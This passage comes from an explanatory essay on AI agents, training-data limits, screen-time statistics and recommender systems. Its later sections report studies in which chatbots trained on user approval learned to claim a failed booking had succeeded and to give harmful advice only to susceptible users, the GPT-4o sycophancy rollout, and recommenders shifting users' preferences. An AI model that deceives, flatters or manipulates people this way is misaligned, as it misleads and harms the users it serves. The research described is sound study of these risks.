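| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 27.1 |
| Top three students in each game | 79.1 | 18.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 23.8 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 9.2 |

The best students beat every agent, but the comparison favours the students because their score is the best result among more than 20 players in each game, while an agent's score averages the best results from three attempts. The average student did worse than every agent except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode, a general-purpose program for running coding agents.

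Li and colleagues also found that after a drop in score, people reached a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time, against 22% for agents. People varied their actions more from one round to the next. The researchers suggest that people change strategy more readily, while agents tend to repeat a method that partly works. After a few failures, one agent decided that it couldn't make more valuable gems, so it kept using recipes it already knew.

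The difference between 33% for people (13 of 39 cases) and 22% for agents (52 of 238) is weak evidence for this. Even if every case were independent, a gap that large would appear by chance more than one time in ten. The 39 cases come only from the top three players in each game, whom the researchers chose for their high peaks, so these players were more likely to have reached new bests. The comparison covers only agents that used Claude Opus 5 and games that stayed the same from round to round.

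Across three models, agents that reread their complete records gained 11.4 points between early and late rounds, while agents that forgot everything lost 1.6. Agents that wrote themselves short lessons gained 10 points and reached slightly higher peak scores than those with complete records, so summaries can work too. But an agent can also overgeneralize from one bad result when it writes a summary. After one combination of gems failed, one agent wrote itself a note never to try a whole group of other combinations, including one that would have succeeded.

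Agents also varied in how well they carried over what they had learned. When the rules stayed the same but the characters or menus changed, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of improvement per round fell by more than half, while Opus 5's fell by only about a seventh. In one case, Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences again, while Opus 5 applied what it had learned from earlier bosses.

These results suggest that training on huge corpora can help models even in games the corpora don't cover. A strong model can form a hypothesis about an unfamiliar game after a few rounds because it has already learned from that training how rules and games tend to work. So models can be very inefficient at learning language and still learn a new text game faster than the average student. This may not hold for a new physical skill, since their experience is mostly text.

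### Pages that open for people only

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list which programs may collect pages and which parts of the site they should leave alone, but the file works only if programs follow it. Owners can also block access with a paywall, a login, or a filter that rejects visitors who behave like bots.

Many site owners began using these restrictions against AI after they saw what developers did with their pages. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the sites in C4, a widely used collection of web text. In about a year, new robots.txt rules had put more than 5% of its text off limits, including more than 28% of the text from the most important and actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45% of the collection. Because the actively maintained sites were the quickest to restrict access, the effect on a model's knowledge is larger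 than the 5% suggests.

A website that is open to any person can still block or delay an AI agent. In the Dentsu test, one retailer blocked every request from the agents while people continued to shop there, and Indian Railways' bot filter held up Kawale's agent. That agent was using his account with his permission, but from the outside it looked much like a ticket tout's software. Such obstacles can cancel any advantage an agent has in reading or planning.

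Owners can also sell access to their data. Fortune (2024) described OpenAI and Google racing to secure high-quality data and sometimes paying for it. A licence can cover archives that no crawler could reach, so a company with enough money may have access to text that is unavailable to a smaller competitor or a reader without a subscription.

Two American rulings from June 2025 help show when copyright law allows companies to train AI models on books without permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge held that training a model on books was fair use, so it needed no permission, but that fair use didn't cover the pirated copies the company had collected for a permanent library. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims over pirated books. Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, another judge in the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour because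 the authors hadn't shown that its model harmed the market for their books. He added that in many other cases training without permission would be illegal. Neither decision binds other courts, and laws differ from country to country.

European privacy law requires a legal basis for using personal data and gives people a right, with exceptions, to have theirs erased. A company can delete a customer's row from a database, but it has no reliable way to remove one person's details from the billions of weights in a trained model. It is easier to remove them before training. The A.X K2 team, for instance, masks personal information at that stage in the text it collects itself.

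### How much human text is left?

The supply of human text is finite, even if AI systems could access every web page. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the public web and similar sources hold about 300 trillion tokens of usable human text, adjusted for quality and repeated use. Epoch AI, where they worked, gives a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing as they had.

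DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens equal about a ninth of the central estimate. Between GPT-3 in 2020 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2026, training sets roughly doubled every year. At that rate, the largest training set would reach 100 trillion tokens in early 2028, 300 trillion in 2029 and 1,000 trillion in 2031. But Qwen3 had used about 35 trillion by May 2025, so the largest published corpora have recently stopped doubling. A growing share of their text is also machine-written, so it is harder to tell how much human text they have used.

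Developers can train on the same text more than once, though *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which the benefit became negligible after about four passes. They can also generate new text, but this risks model collapse. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) explains that when each model in a series learns from the previous one's output, the models gradually lose the rare cases. Each model produces a little too much common material and too little unusual material, and the next one learns from that skewed sample. Rewording human text, as DatologyAI did, should reduce the risk because the original pages keep supplying the unusual cases.

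Some people think the shortage of training data is mostly a matter of access. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes claims by Elon Musk and by Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, that the supply had peaked, and points out that nearly all AI models learned from the public web. OpenMined builds tools for working with private data, so it has a stake in the answer, but companies, hospitals and governments clearly hold many records that web crawlers have never collected. The obstacles to using those records are consent, confidentiality and price.

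### Knowledge nobody wrote down

Some data is unavailable under any licence because nobody recorded it. The BabyLM organisers wanted their corpus to resemble what children hear, but they found fewer than 10 million words of transcribed speech to children. A single child hears 10 million words in one and a half to five years. Transcribed speech to children made up 5% of their 100-million-word corpus, and they filled much of the rest with material such as scripted speech, children's books and simplified English.

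In most workplaces, written procedures leave out things that experienced staff know. A manual describes the official way to approve a purchase, but a clerk who has been there for ten years knows which supplier always sends the wrong invoice and whom to call about it. An agent with access to the company's email can reconstruct some of this from old complaints. If the clerk always sorted it out by phone, the agent will find no record and will have to ask her or learn from its own mistakes.

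## How much time people spend in digital environments

The clerk's phone calls leave no record that an agent can read, but she probably spends much of the rest of her day using software. Published averages for time in digital environments range from under an hour a day to more than nine. Most of that range comes from differences in what researchers count and how they count it, though habits also vary by country.

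### Three ways to count one evening

Researchers can ask people to estimate their screen time, ask them to account for a day activity by activity, or use software that records when a device is active. Suppose someone watches a two-hour film on television and spends 45 minutes of that time scrolling through social media on a phone. A survey that asks about each medium separately would count two hours of television and 45 minutes of social media, if the viewer remembers both, for a total of two and three-quarter hours even though only two hours passed. A diary of main activities would show two hours of television and no phone use. Software on the phone would record the 45 minutes but not the film.

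People's estimates of their time online depend on memory, and short glances at a phone are easy to forget. Vălușescu, in *Dependența de telefon, „boala” secolului*, reports on a 2026 study for Romania's telecoms regulator, in which 1,450 people aged 14 and over averaged 4 hours 19 minutes online a day. His own phone had logged 6 hours 23 minutes, but he may use his phone more than the respondents do, so the difference doesn't show that they guessed low. The regulator also interviewed people online and included only those who had used online platforms in the past year, so the average doesn't cover people who stay offline.

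The best-known diary is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). In 2025 interviewers phoned about 6,100 Americans aged 15 and over and asked each to account for the previous day, from 4 am to 4 am. The survey records only one activity at a time, so the day always adds up to 24 hours. People who did two things at once name the main one, or if they can't decide, the interviewer takes whichever they mentioned first. The other activity isn't recorded, including anything done on a second screen. The survey also classifies activities by purpose rather than device, so buying shoes online counts as shopping and answering a colleague's email counts as work.

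Software that records device use doesn't rely on people's memory, but it covers only the devices it runs on. It may count a page that nobody is looking at, and it can't easily identify who is using a shared tablet. Adding up time across devices counts overlapping use twice. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, cites an estimate of 9 hours 4 minutes a day spent with digital media in the United States, including 4 hours 23 minutes on mobile devices, and explains that such totals count each screen separately.

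### A week of online media

The most widely quoted global averages use survey data collected by GWI, a market research company. As of 2024, it surveyed 960,000 internet users a year in 54 markets (GWI, 2024). Meltwater's *Digital 2027 Report* (October 2026) puts average time on social media and online video platforms at 19 hours 18 minutes a week, or about 2 hours 45 minutes a day, up 3.8% in a year.

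The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber gives the report's figure for all online media as 34 hours 16 minutes a week, or 4 hours 54 minutes a day. This covers social media, online video, news, podcasts, music and television over the internet. If GWI adds the categories up, an hour of music during an hour of scrolling counts as two hours. The total is close to the previous year's, which Kemp (2025) calculated in *Digital 2026 Global Overview Report* as about 33½ hours, or 29% of waking life. Kemp writes the annual reports that Meltwater helps to publish.

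These averages combine groups that spend very different amounts of time online. In Kemp's 2025 figures, women aged 16 to 24 spent 25 hours 45 minutes a week on social and video feeds, while men over 65 spent a little over an hour a day. Internet users in Turkey spend 43 hours 28 minutes a week on online media, nine hours more than the world average.

Averages for single apps count only the people who use each app, so adding them together overstates the average person's total. TikTok's users spend 1 hour 55 minutes a day in the app, Instagram's 1 hour 40 minutes and YouTube's 1 hour 28 minutes. These add up to just over five hours, far more than the 2 hours 45 minutes for all social media and video, because many people use only one or two of the three.

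### Where 6 hours 38 minutes came from

Many articles still quote a higher number from DataReportal's *Digital 2025* (2025), which put the average adult internet user's time online at 6 hours 38 minutes a day, roughly 40% of waking life. This figure also came from GWI, but it covered all time online, including activities such as banking and shopping, while the 34-hour figure covers only media.

GWI also changed its questions about media in late 2024. It used to ask about an average day, with options up to more than ten hours. GWI's *Time spent on media* explains that the new questions ask about the most recent day, which people remember better, and that the highest option is now four hours or more. To put old and new answers on one scale, GWI counts anything above four hours as four. Suppose three people watch online video for one, three and eight hours. Their true average is four hours,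 but the capped average is 2 hours 40 minutes.

DataReportal's *Notes on Data Variance, Mismatches, and Curiosities* warns against comparing figures for media time from before and after April 2025. The older figure of 6 hours 38 minutes a day comes to about 46 hours a week, and the newer figure is 34 hours. The two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that people cut their time online by a quarter.

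### Devices in Britain, diaries in America

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, measures time online through people's devices. Its *From apps to AI search* (2025), a summary of the latest annual *Online Nation* report, says adults spent an average of four and a half hours a day online, ten minutes more than the year before. Women averaged 4 hours 43 minutes, 26 minutes more than men. In the previous edition, according to informitv's *Alphabet and Meta dominate online time* (2024), the total covered phones, tablets and computers, and more than three-quarters of it was on phones. Adults aged 18 to 24 averaged just over six hours.

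To turn this into a share of waking life, divide it by the hours a person is awake:

4.5 / (24 − 9) = 30%.

The nine hours of sleep come from the American diaries, which include naps and time spent lying awake. If people sleep seven and a half hours, they are awake for 16.5 hours and spend 27% of that time online, rather than 30%. People often use a phone while they cook or travel, so some of their time online doesn't replace other activities.

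The American diaries give much lower figures for leisure on a computer. According to PPC Land, people averaged 24 minutes a day on games and 13 minutes on other leisure computer use in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' combined figure of 37 minutes, up from 25 in 2015, includes both social media and board games. Few people would name scrolling as their main activity for a given hour, which probably explains much of the gap between 37 minutes and the hours that other methods find.

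Television and other video took 2 hours 37 minutes, but only part of that counts as time in a digital environment. A streaming service responds to what each viewer selects, while a broadcast received through an aerial is the same for everyone. Nielsen, which measures television audiences, found that streaming made up 48.6% of American television viewing in May 2026. At that share, about 76 of the 157 minutes would be streaming, though Nielsen and the diaries define viewing differently. The diaries also have a gap because a government shutdown stopped interviews for six weeks in the autumn of 2025.

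| Average time | Who | Method | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h 45 min a day | Internet users in GWI's markets, 2026 | Survey | Social media and online video |
| 4 h 54 min a day | Same | Survey | All online media |
| 6 h 38 min a day | Adult internet users, before GWI's change | Survey | All time online |
| 4 h 19 min a day | Romanians aged 14 and over who use online platforms, 2026 | Survey | All time online |
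| 4 h 30 min a day | Adults in the UK, 2025 | Device records | Phones, tablets and computers |
| 2 h 37 min a day | Americans aged 15 and over, 2025 | Diary | Television and other video |
| 37 min a day | Same | Diary | Games and leisure computer use |

### Hours at work

Leisure figures leave out work, which may account for the longest stretch of screen time in an office worker's day. The American diaries record how long people work but not how much of that time they spend at a computer. Americans aged 15 and over worked an average of 3 hours 2 minutes a day in 2025, counting retired people and days off, so work added at most that much computer time to the average day. If people spent half of their working time at a computer, work added about an hour and a half.

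A desk job adds much more time. Full-time employees worked an average of 8.5 hours on the weekdays they worked. An employee who spends six of those hours at a computer is in a digital environment for 40% of a 15-hour waking day, before counting any leisure. Those six hours exceed the average British adult's total daily time online, though that figure probably excludes most work on employers' computers.

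Figures on working from home give a rough idea of who works on screens, but not of how many people do. On days they worked, 35% of employed Americans did at least some of their work at home, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The share was 51% among workers aged 25 and over with a bachelor's degree or higher, and 19% among those with a high school diploma and no college. Most work that people can do at home presumably involves a computer. But 70% of employed people did some work at their workplace, and many of them use computers too, such as nurses who update patients' records on a ward.

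### Children and teenagers

*Online habits* describes a study in which Ofcom uses software to record which sites and apps children aged 8 to 14 visit and for how long. The children spend almost three hours a day online on average, rising from about two hours at ages 8 and 9 to four hours at 13 and 14. These figures cover phones, tablets and computers but not games consoles, so they understate screen time for children who play on consoles.

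Children spend about 48 minutes a day on YouTube and 45 on Snapchat, together around half of their total time online. Depending on the service, 15% to 24% of the time they spend on YouTube, Snapchat, TikTok and WhatsApp is between 9 pm and 5 am.

In American time-use diaries, 15- to 19-year-olds spend an hour and a half a day playing games or using a computer for leisure, more than any other age group. They also spend an average of almost three and a half hours a day on education. The diaries don't distinguish lessons on a laptop from lessons with a textbook, so they don't show how much of teenagers' school time is digital, just as they don't show how much of adults' work time is.

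### People who are not online

Kemp's *Digital 2027 Global Overview Report* estimates that 6.15 billion people, or 73.9% of the world's population, used the internet in October 2026, while about 2.17 billion did not. A year earlier, Kemp found that most of the offline population lived in Southern Asia and Central Africa, including more than 440 million people in India. About 86% of city dwellers worldwide were online, compared with 55% of people in rural areas. Among women, 71% were online, compared with 76% of men.

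Cost and lack of electricity keep some people offline. In the Central African Republic, where 12% of people used the internet, the cheapest regular mobile data plan cost more than a quarter of a typical monthly income. In Ethiopia, barely half the population has electricity.

Averages for internet users overstate how much time humanity as a whole spends online because they exclude people who are offline. If all 6.15 billion users matched GWI's average of 19 hours 18 minutes a week on social media and video, they would spend some 17 billion hours a day on them in total. Averaged across everyone alive, that is about 14 hours 15 minutes a week, or two hours a day. Both results are probably too high, because GWI's figures leave out children under 16 and many of the poorest countries, where people tend to have less access.

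### Counting people who use AI

Kemp estimates that 3.24 billion people, or 38.9% of the world's population, used a generative AI service in October 2026. These services, such as ChatGPT, produce text, images or other material. The estimate starts from user numbers that the companies report, and Kemp warns that it may count some people more than once, since one person may have separate work and personal accounts. If a quarter were duplicates, the total would be about 2.4 billion people, or 29% of the population.

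Kemp's reported growth rate of 57.2% in a year also warrants caution. It implies a starting point of about 2.06 billion in October 2025, but his published estimate at the time was only "more than 1 billion", because the data were too thin for a more precise figure. GWI's survey offers a partial check. It found more than 1.1 billion monthly adult users of ChatGPT alone in the second quarter of 2026, which Kemp says closely matches the numbers he uses for that service.

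National surveys avoid counting duplicate accounts by asking people directly. OFFNews' *31,9% от българите са използвали интернет* reports official Bulgarian figures showing that 45.3% of people used generative AI in 2026, twice the share of the year before. Only 14.4% used it for work. The share among people aged 65 to 74 rose from 3.3% to 11.8%. In Britain, Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that 81% of children aged 8 to 17 had used a chatbot in the past six months, compared with 64% of adults. But a Microsoft index cited by TRT Haber puts active use in Turkey at 18.9% of people aged 15 to 64, even though internet users there spend far more time online than average. The low figure probably reflects a stricter definition of use as well as real differences between countries.

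These counts don't measure time, since someone who asks one question a month adds as much to the 3.24 billion as someone who uses a chatbot all day. Ofcom came closer by also asking how often children used chatbots. Of the children who used them, 35% did so daily, which is about 28% of all children aged 8 to 17.

User counts also miss people who encounter AI without looking for it. About 30% of searches in Britain now show an AI-written summary, and 53% of adults say they see such summaries often. Most of them were looking for a web page.

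### Who chooses what appears on the screen

Learning systems select what people see during only part of their screen time. A person who opens a video app and watches whatever plays next leaves most of the choice to a recommender system, which may also learn from how long they watch each video. Screen time also includes activities such as writing a letter, in which the person chooses every word.

Ofcom reports that British adults spend more than half their time online on services owned by Alphabet (including Google and YouTube) or Meta (including Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp). That share shows how concentrated the market is, but it's a poor measure of how much of what people see online is chosen by a learning system. It includes WhatsApp, where users mainly read messages from people they know, and Google Maps, where they usually have a destination in mind. It leaves out TikTok, whose main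 feed consists of recommendations.

Kemp compared the total time that Android users worldwide spent in the largest social apps in August 2025, with YouTube set at 100. WhatsApp scored 63.7, Facebook 62.3, Instagram 56.0 and TikTok 55.1. YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which all recommend posts or videos, therefore accounted for about 81% of the time spent in these five apps, and WhatsApp for the rest. The share spent on recommended content was lower than 81%, because people also search YouTube for particular songs and message friends on Instagram.

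The split is different on desktop computers. PPC Land cites a Northeastern University study of desktop browsing in which social media took 25.3% of the time and email 24.9%. An inbox mostly shows what other people have sent, though a learning system usually filters out the spam. In a search engine, the user enters the query and a learning system helps rank the results.

Streaming makes the boundary harder to draw. A viewer may pick a series from a row of recommendations and then watch six episodes in an evening. The recommendation system's influence looks large if measured in hours, but it influenced only one decision.

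The 2 hours 45 minutes a day spent on social media and online video is the closest available figure for time spent with recommender systems. It is about 17% of a 16.5-hour waking day. It includes videos people looked up themselves and posts from friends they chose to follow, but leaves out recommendations in shops, music apps and news sites.

Time spent with chatbots needs a separate count, because the user chooses the subject and the model writes each reply during the conversation. Current estimates of monthly users don't measure how much time people spend this way.

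## Systems that learn from people while they are online

Each time someone finishes a video or swipes it away, the app gets another piece of training data. Recommender systems often update their weights daily or even continuously, and they train one shared model on the behaviour of all their users. This makes them closer than today's chatbots to the copies with a common memory that Bostrom describes.

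### How a feed picks the next post

X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed, so outsiders can follow the main steps. When someone opens the app, the system fetches a record of what that person recently liked, replied to or shared. It collects recent posts from accounts the person follows, adds posts from strangers that match the person's history, and removes duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. A model based on the design of the Grok chatbot then estimates how likely the person is to take each of 15 actions on each post, such as liking it, replying, lingering over it or reporting it. The system combines the estimates into a score,

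score = *w*₁ × P(action 1) + *w*₂ × P(action 2) + … ,

and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. Likes and shares have positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones.

The weights strongly affect which posts a person sees first. Suppose a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −200. A friend's holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.30. An angry political post with an 8% chance of a like, a 6% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.48, so it goes first, even though the person is less likely to like it. If a report counted −500 instead, the angry post would score 0.18 and the photo would go first.

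The app then records what the person did, and training adjusts the model to make its next predictions more accurate. *OneRec-Think* (2025) describes a model at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that trains daily on about 20 billion tokens of new user behaviour. Kuaishou's system for live-stream advertising, described in *TAGR* (2026), trains continually on small batches and copies the new weights to its servers at intervals. TikTok also keeps updating its models with new feedback, according to the *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026).

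### Fifty billion observations a day

*UniFormer* (Chen, Jiao et al., 2026) reports that Kuaishou's platform has more than 400 million daily users and logs over 50 billion interactions a day. That is about 580,000 a second, or 125 a day per user. At that rate, one person would need more than a million years to produce a single day's log. YouTube's short videos probably generate even more data, since YouTube says they average 200 billion views a day.

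The user sees much less. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese short-video app of similar size. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day, watches 120 of them for at least five seconds and spends 1.8 hours in the app. The app sends 10 to 20 videos at a time. The user doesn't see the videos it considered but didn't send, the predictions behind the ranking, or what the app showed anyone else.

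A platform can also run experiments that no user could run on the platform. Chen and colleagues sent 5% of Kuaishou's traffic to a new ranking model for seven days, and time spent in the main app rose by 0.102%. For someone who uses the app 1.8 hours a day, that is an extra 6.6 seconds. The uncertainty in a comparison between two averages is roughly

*σ* × √(2/*n*),

where *σ* is how much the individual values vary and *n* is the number of values in each group. If daily use varies by an hour between people, two groups of 20 million users give an uncertainty of about one second, so 6.6 seconds stands out clearly. Now suppose one user wants to detect the same change in their own habits, and their use varies by 30 minutes from day to day. They would need about 1,600 years of records from before the change and another 1,600 from after it.

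These logs record what people did, but not whether they were glad they did it. A video may play to the end because the viewer finds it useful or upsetting, or because they have fallen asleep.

### A bedtime reminder that increased late-night viewing

Luo and colleagues studied a campaign in which the platform's ranking system learned something its staff hadn't intended. In spring 2022 the platform recruited 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, it raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 am and 5 am until one appeared in the user's feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

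During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for several weeks afterward. Luo and colleagues think the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect their interest in it. The reminders produced new evidence, and the system responded with more celebrity videos.

The experiment was large and randomized, but the effect is surprisingly large. About 18% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the other group. If the 2.18% increase is an average over everyone in the campaign group, the people who saw a reminder because of the campaign increased their use by around 13% of the average, which is a lot for one clip of under 30 seconds. The explanation is also inferred from changes in people's feeds and behaviour.

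Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't show whether the system served these users or harmed them. They got more of what they evidently wanted to watch, but at an hour when the platform's operators thought they should be asleep.

### Two ways to make better predictions

A system that predicts clicks can improve by learning more about its users or because its users become easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the second route auto-induced distributional shift, which occurs when a system's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. The shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer, but Krueger and colleagues would consider it a form of cheating in a news feed.

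Designers can try to prevent this by training a system only on immediate results, so that it gains nothing from changing people now to get better results later. Krueger and colleagues used a simple game to test whether this works. In each round, a program cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and its choice in the previous round.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
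| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A program that maximises only its current reward should therefore always defect, and ordinary learning programs mostly did. When the researchers ran many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, the programs often cooperated. Each copy still learned only from its current reward, but copies that had cooperated in the previous round tended to score better, so they were more likely to be kept and copied.

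The same selection method had a similar effect on a simulated news site, where each article a user saw increased their interest in its topic and could make them more or less likely to return. Predictions became accurate sooner, but the users' interests drifted faster and further. Rotating the programs between different copies of the environment fixed the problem in the simple game but not on the news site.

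Krueger and colleagues built the drift into their simulation, so it can't show how much real users change. The result matters because companies test several versions of a feed and keep the one with the most engagement, which is loosely similar to the selection step. A version could win such a test partly by changing its users, even if nobody designed it to and the model inside it only predicts the next click.

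Some recommender systems optimize directly for long-term engagement. Suppose an app can show a user cookery videos, which they watch for 6 minutes a session, or celebrity gossip, which they watch for 4. After ten sessions of gossip, the user develops a taste for it and watches for 10 minutes a session. Over the first ten sessions, cookery gets 60 minutes of viewing and gossip gets 40, but over 30 sessions, cookery gets 180 and gossip gets 240. A system that optimizes only for the next session will show cookery, while one that plans for 30 sessions can get more viewing time by changing the user's taste.

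Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to check for this before a company releases a new system. They train a model on past behaviour to predict how users' preferences would change, then compare the result with "safe" changes, such as those that would occur if the app showed items at random. The measure is

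*D* is the value of the chosen items under the new preferences minus their value under the safe preferences, summed over time.

In the example, if the user's taste would otherwise have stayed the same, the two values are equal for the first ten sessions. In each of the next 20, the user watches for 10 minutes, but with their original taste they would have watched the same videos for only 4, so *D* is 20 × 6 = 120 minutes. Someone using ordinary engagement figures would count those minutes as a success.

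In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the recommender system that planned ahead pushed users' preferences towards a single point, and the short-sighted system did so less strongly. When the researchers scored each system with a penalty for unsafe shifts, the planner did 35% worse than the short-sighted system, which did 40% worse than one trained to avoid such shifts. The method for identifying unsafe shifts is cautious by design and would also flag someone who discovers a new hobby through the app and is happy about it. Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind real recommender systems have.

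### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot can also learn from its users' reactions if its developer collects ratings and trains it on them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what might go wrong. They had other language models play the users of a small, safety-trained language model from Meta and rate its replies. After each round, they trained the Meta model to produce more replies like those that had earned high ratings.

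In one set of conversations, the chatbot tried to book a trip but its booking tool failed. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of travelling. In conversations that resembled therapy, it learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use when users wanted to hear that these were fine.

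Few real users would reward harmful advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy test with only 2% of users rewarding it. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave harmful advice only to them, while treating the other 98% normally. Training favours this because giving everyone the same advice, whether good or bad, loses approval from one of the groups. The chatbot gets the highest ratings by telling the two groups apart, which is also what ordinary personalisation does.

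Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. Adding safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking test it replaced lies with subtler attempts to put users off.

All the users in these experiments were simulated. The descriptions of susceptible users made them easy to identify, although the effect persisted when the researchers stopped calling them gullible. The largest model they tested had 27 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models. The study shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often that happens in real products.

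A milder problem did reach real users in 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

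The update also did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery, and OpenAI went ahead. It finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began to restore the old version the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

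OpenAI's account is an early assessment by the company responsible, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. It gives no evidence that the model singled out susceptible people, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did. But it confirms that training on approval can produce a model that users rate well at first but its developer considers harmful. OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release.

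### Changing what real people see

Researchers have measured the effects of engagement ranking on real users most thoroughly in politics. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) reports a February 2023 study of 806 American Twitter users. For each user, the researchers collected two sets of tweets: the first ten that the ranking algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants then answered questions about the tweets in random order.

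The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24), and they made readers feel worse about that side (by 0.17). A standard deviation is a typical amount by which answers differ. Participants didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose, even though earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, so time spent is an unreliable guide to what people say they want.

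Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the tweets each person said they valued most. This feed contained less anger and hostility, but it may have contained more posts that matched the reader's views. The study measured reactions to individual tweets, so it doesn't show whether anyone's opinions changed. X has since rebuilt its ranking system, so the exact figures may no longer apply.

The largest experiments on opinions took place around the 2020 US election, in a collaboration between academics and Meta. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, switched consenting users of Facebook and Instagram to feeds that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. After three months, their political knowledge, their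 views on issues and their feelings about the other party hadn't changed significantly.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced how much 23,377 Facebook users saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such sources provided 36% of what these users saw, compared with 54% for the control group. Over three months, eight measures of political attitudes showed no detectable change, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. A third experiment in the project, which cut the number of reshared posts, also left attitudes unchanged, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

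A smaller experiment that targeted hostile posts did find an effect. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports on 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved them down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Each shift was about as large as three years' change in American attitudes, or slightly larger. Most participants didn't notice any change in their feeds.

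| Study | Who took part | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | 806 Twitter users | Nothing; they rated tweets from two rankings | Engagement ranking showed angrier tweets |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram users, 3 months | Newest posts first | Less time spent, no significant change in attitudes |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 Facebook users, 3 months | A third less from like-minded sources | No detectable change in eight attitudes |
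| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users, 1 week of changed feeds | Fewer or more hostile political posts | About 2 degrees warmer or colder |
| Luo and colleagues | 200,000 short-video users, 1 week | One boosted bedtime reminder | 2.18% more use |

These results conflict less than they seem to. The median Facebook user's feed was only 6.9% political, while politics made up about a third of what Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw, partly because the researchers screened out people with little political content. Nyhan and colleagues also changed whose posts people saw, which reduces hostility only indirectly. And if the standard deviation of people's ratings of the other party is about 20 degrees, a shift of 2 degrees is only 0.1 standard deviations, small enough for the Facebook study to have missed. By Piccardi and colleagues' estimate, the true effect of seeing fewer hostile posts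 could be anywhere from almost nothing to 4 degrees.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how long people used X or how often they liked and reshared posts. This suggests that a platform could show less hostile content without losing many users, but the experiment was too small to rule out a drop that would matter commercially. Kuaishou measures improvements of a tenth of a percent, and a study of 1,256 people could not detect a change that small.

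### Persuasion through facts, accurate or not

Unlike a feed, which can only choose among existing posts, a chatbot can write a new argument in reply to what its user has just said. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how well this persuades people. Their three experiments tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants.

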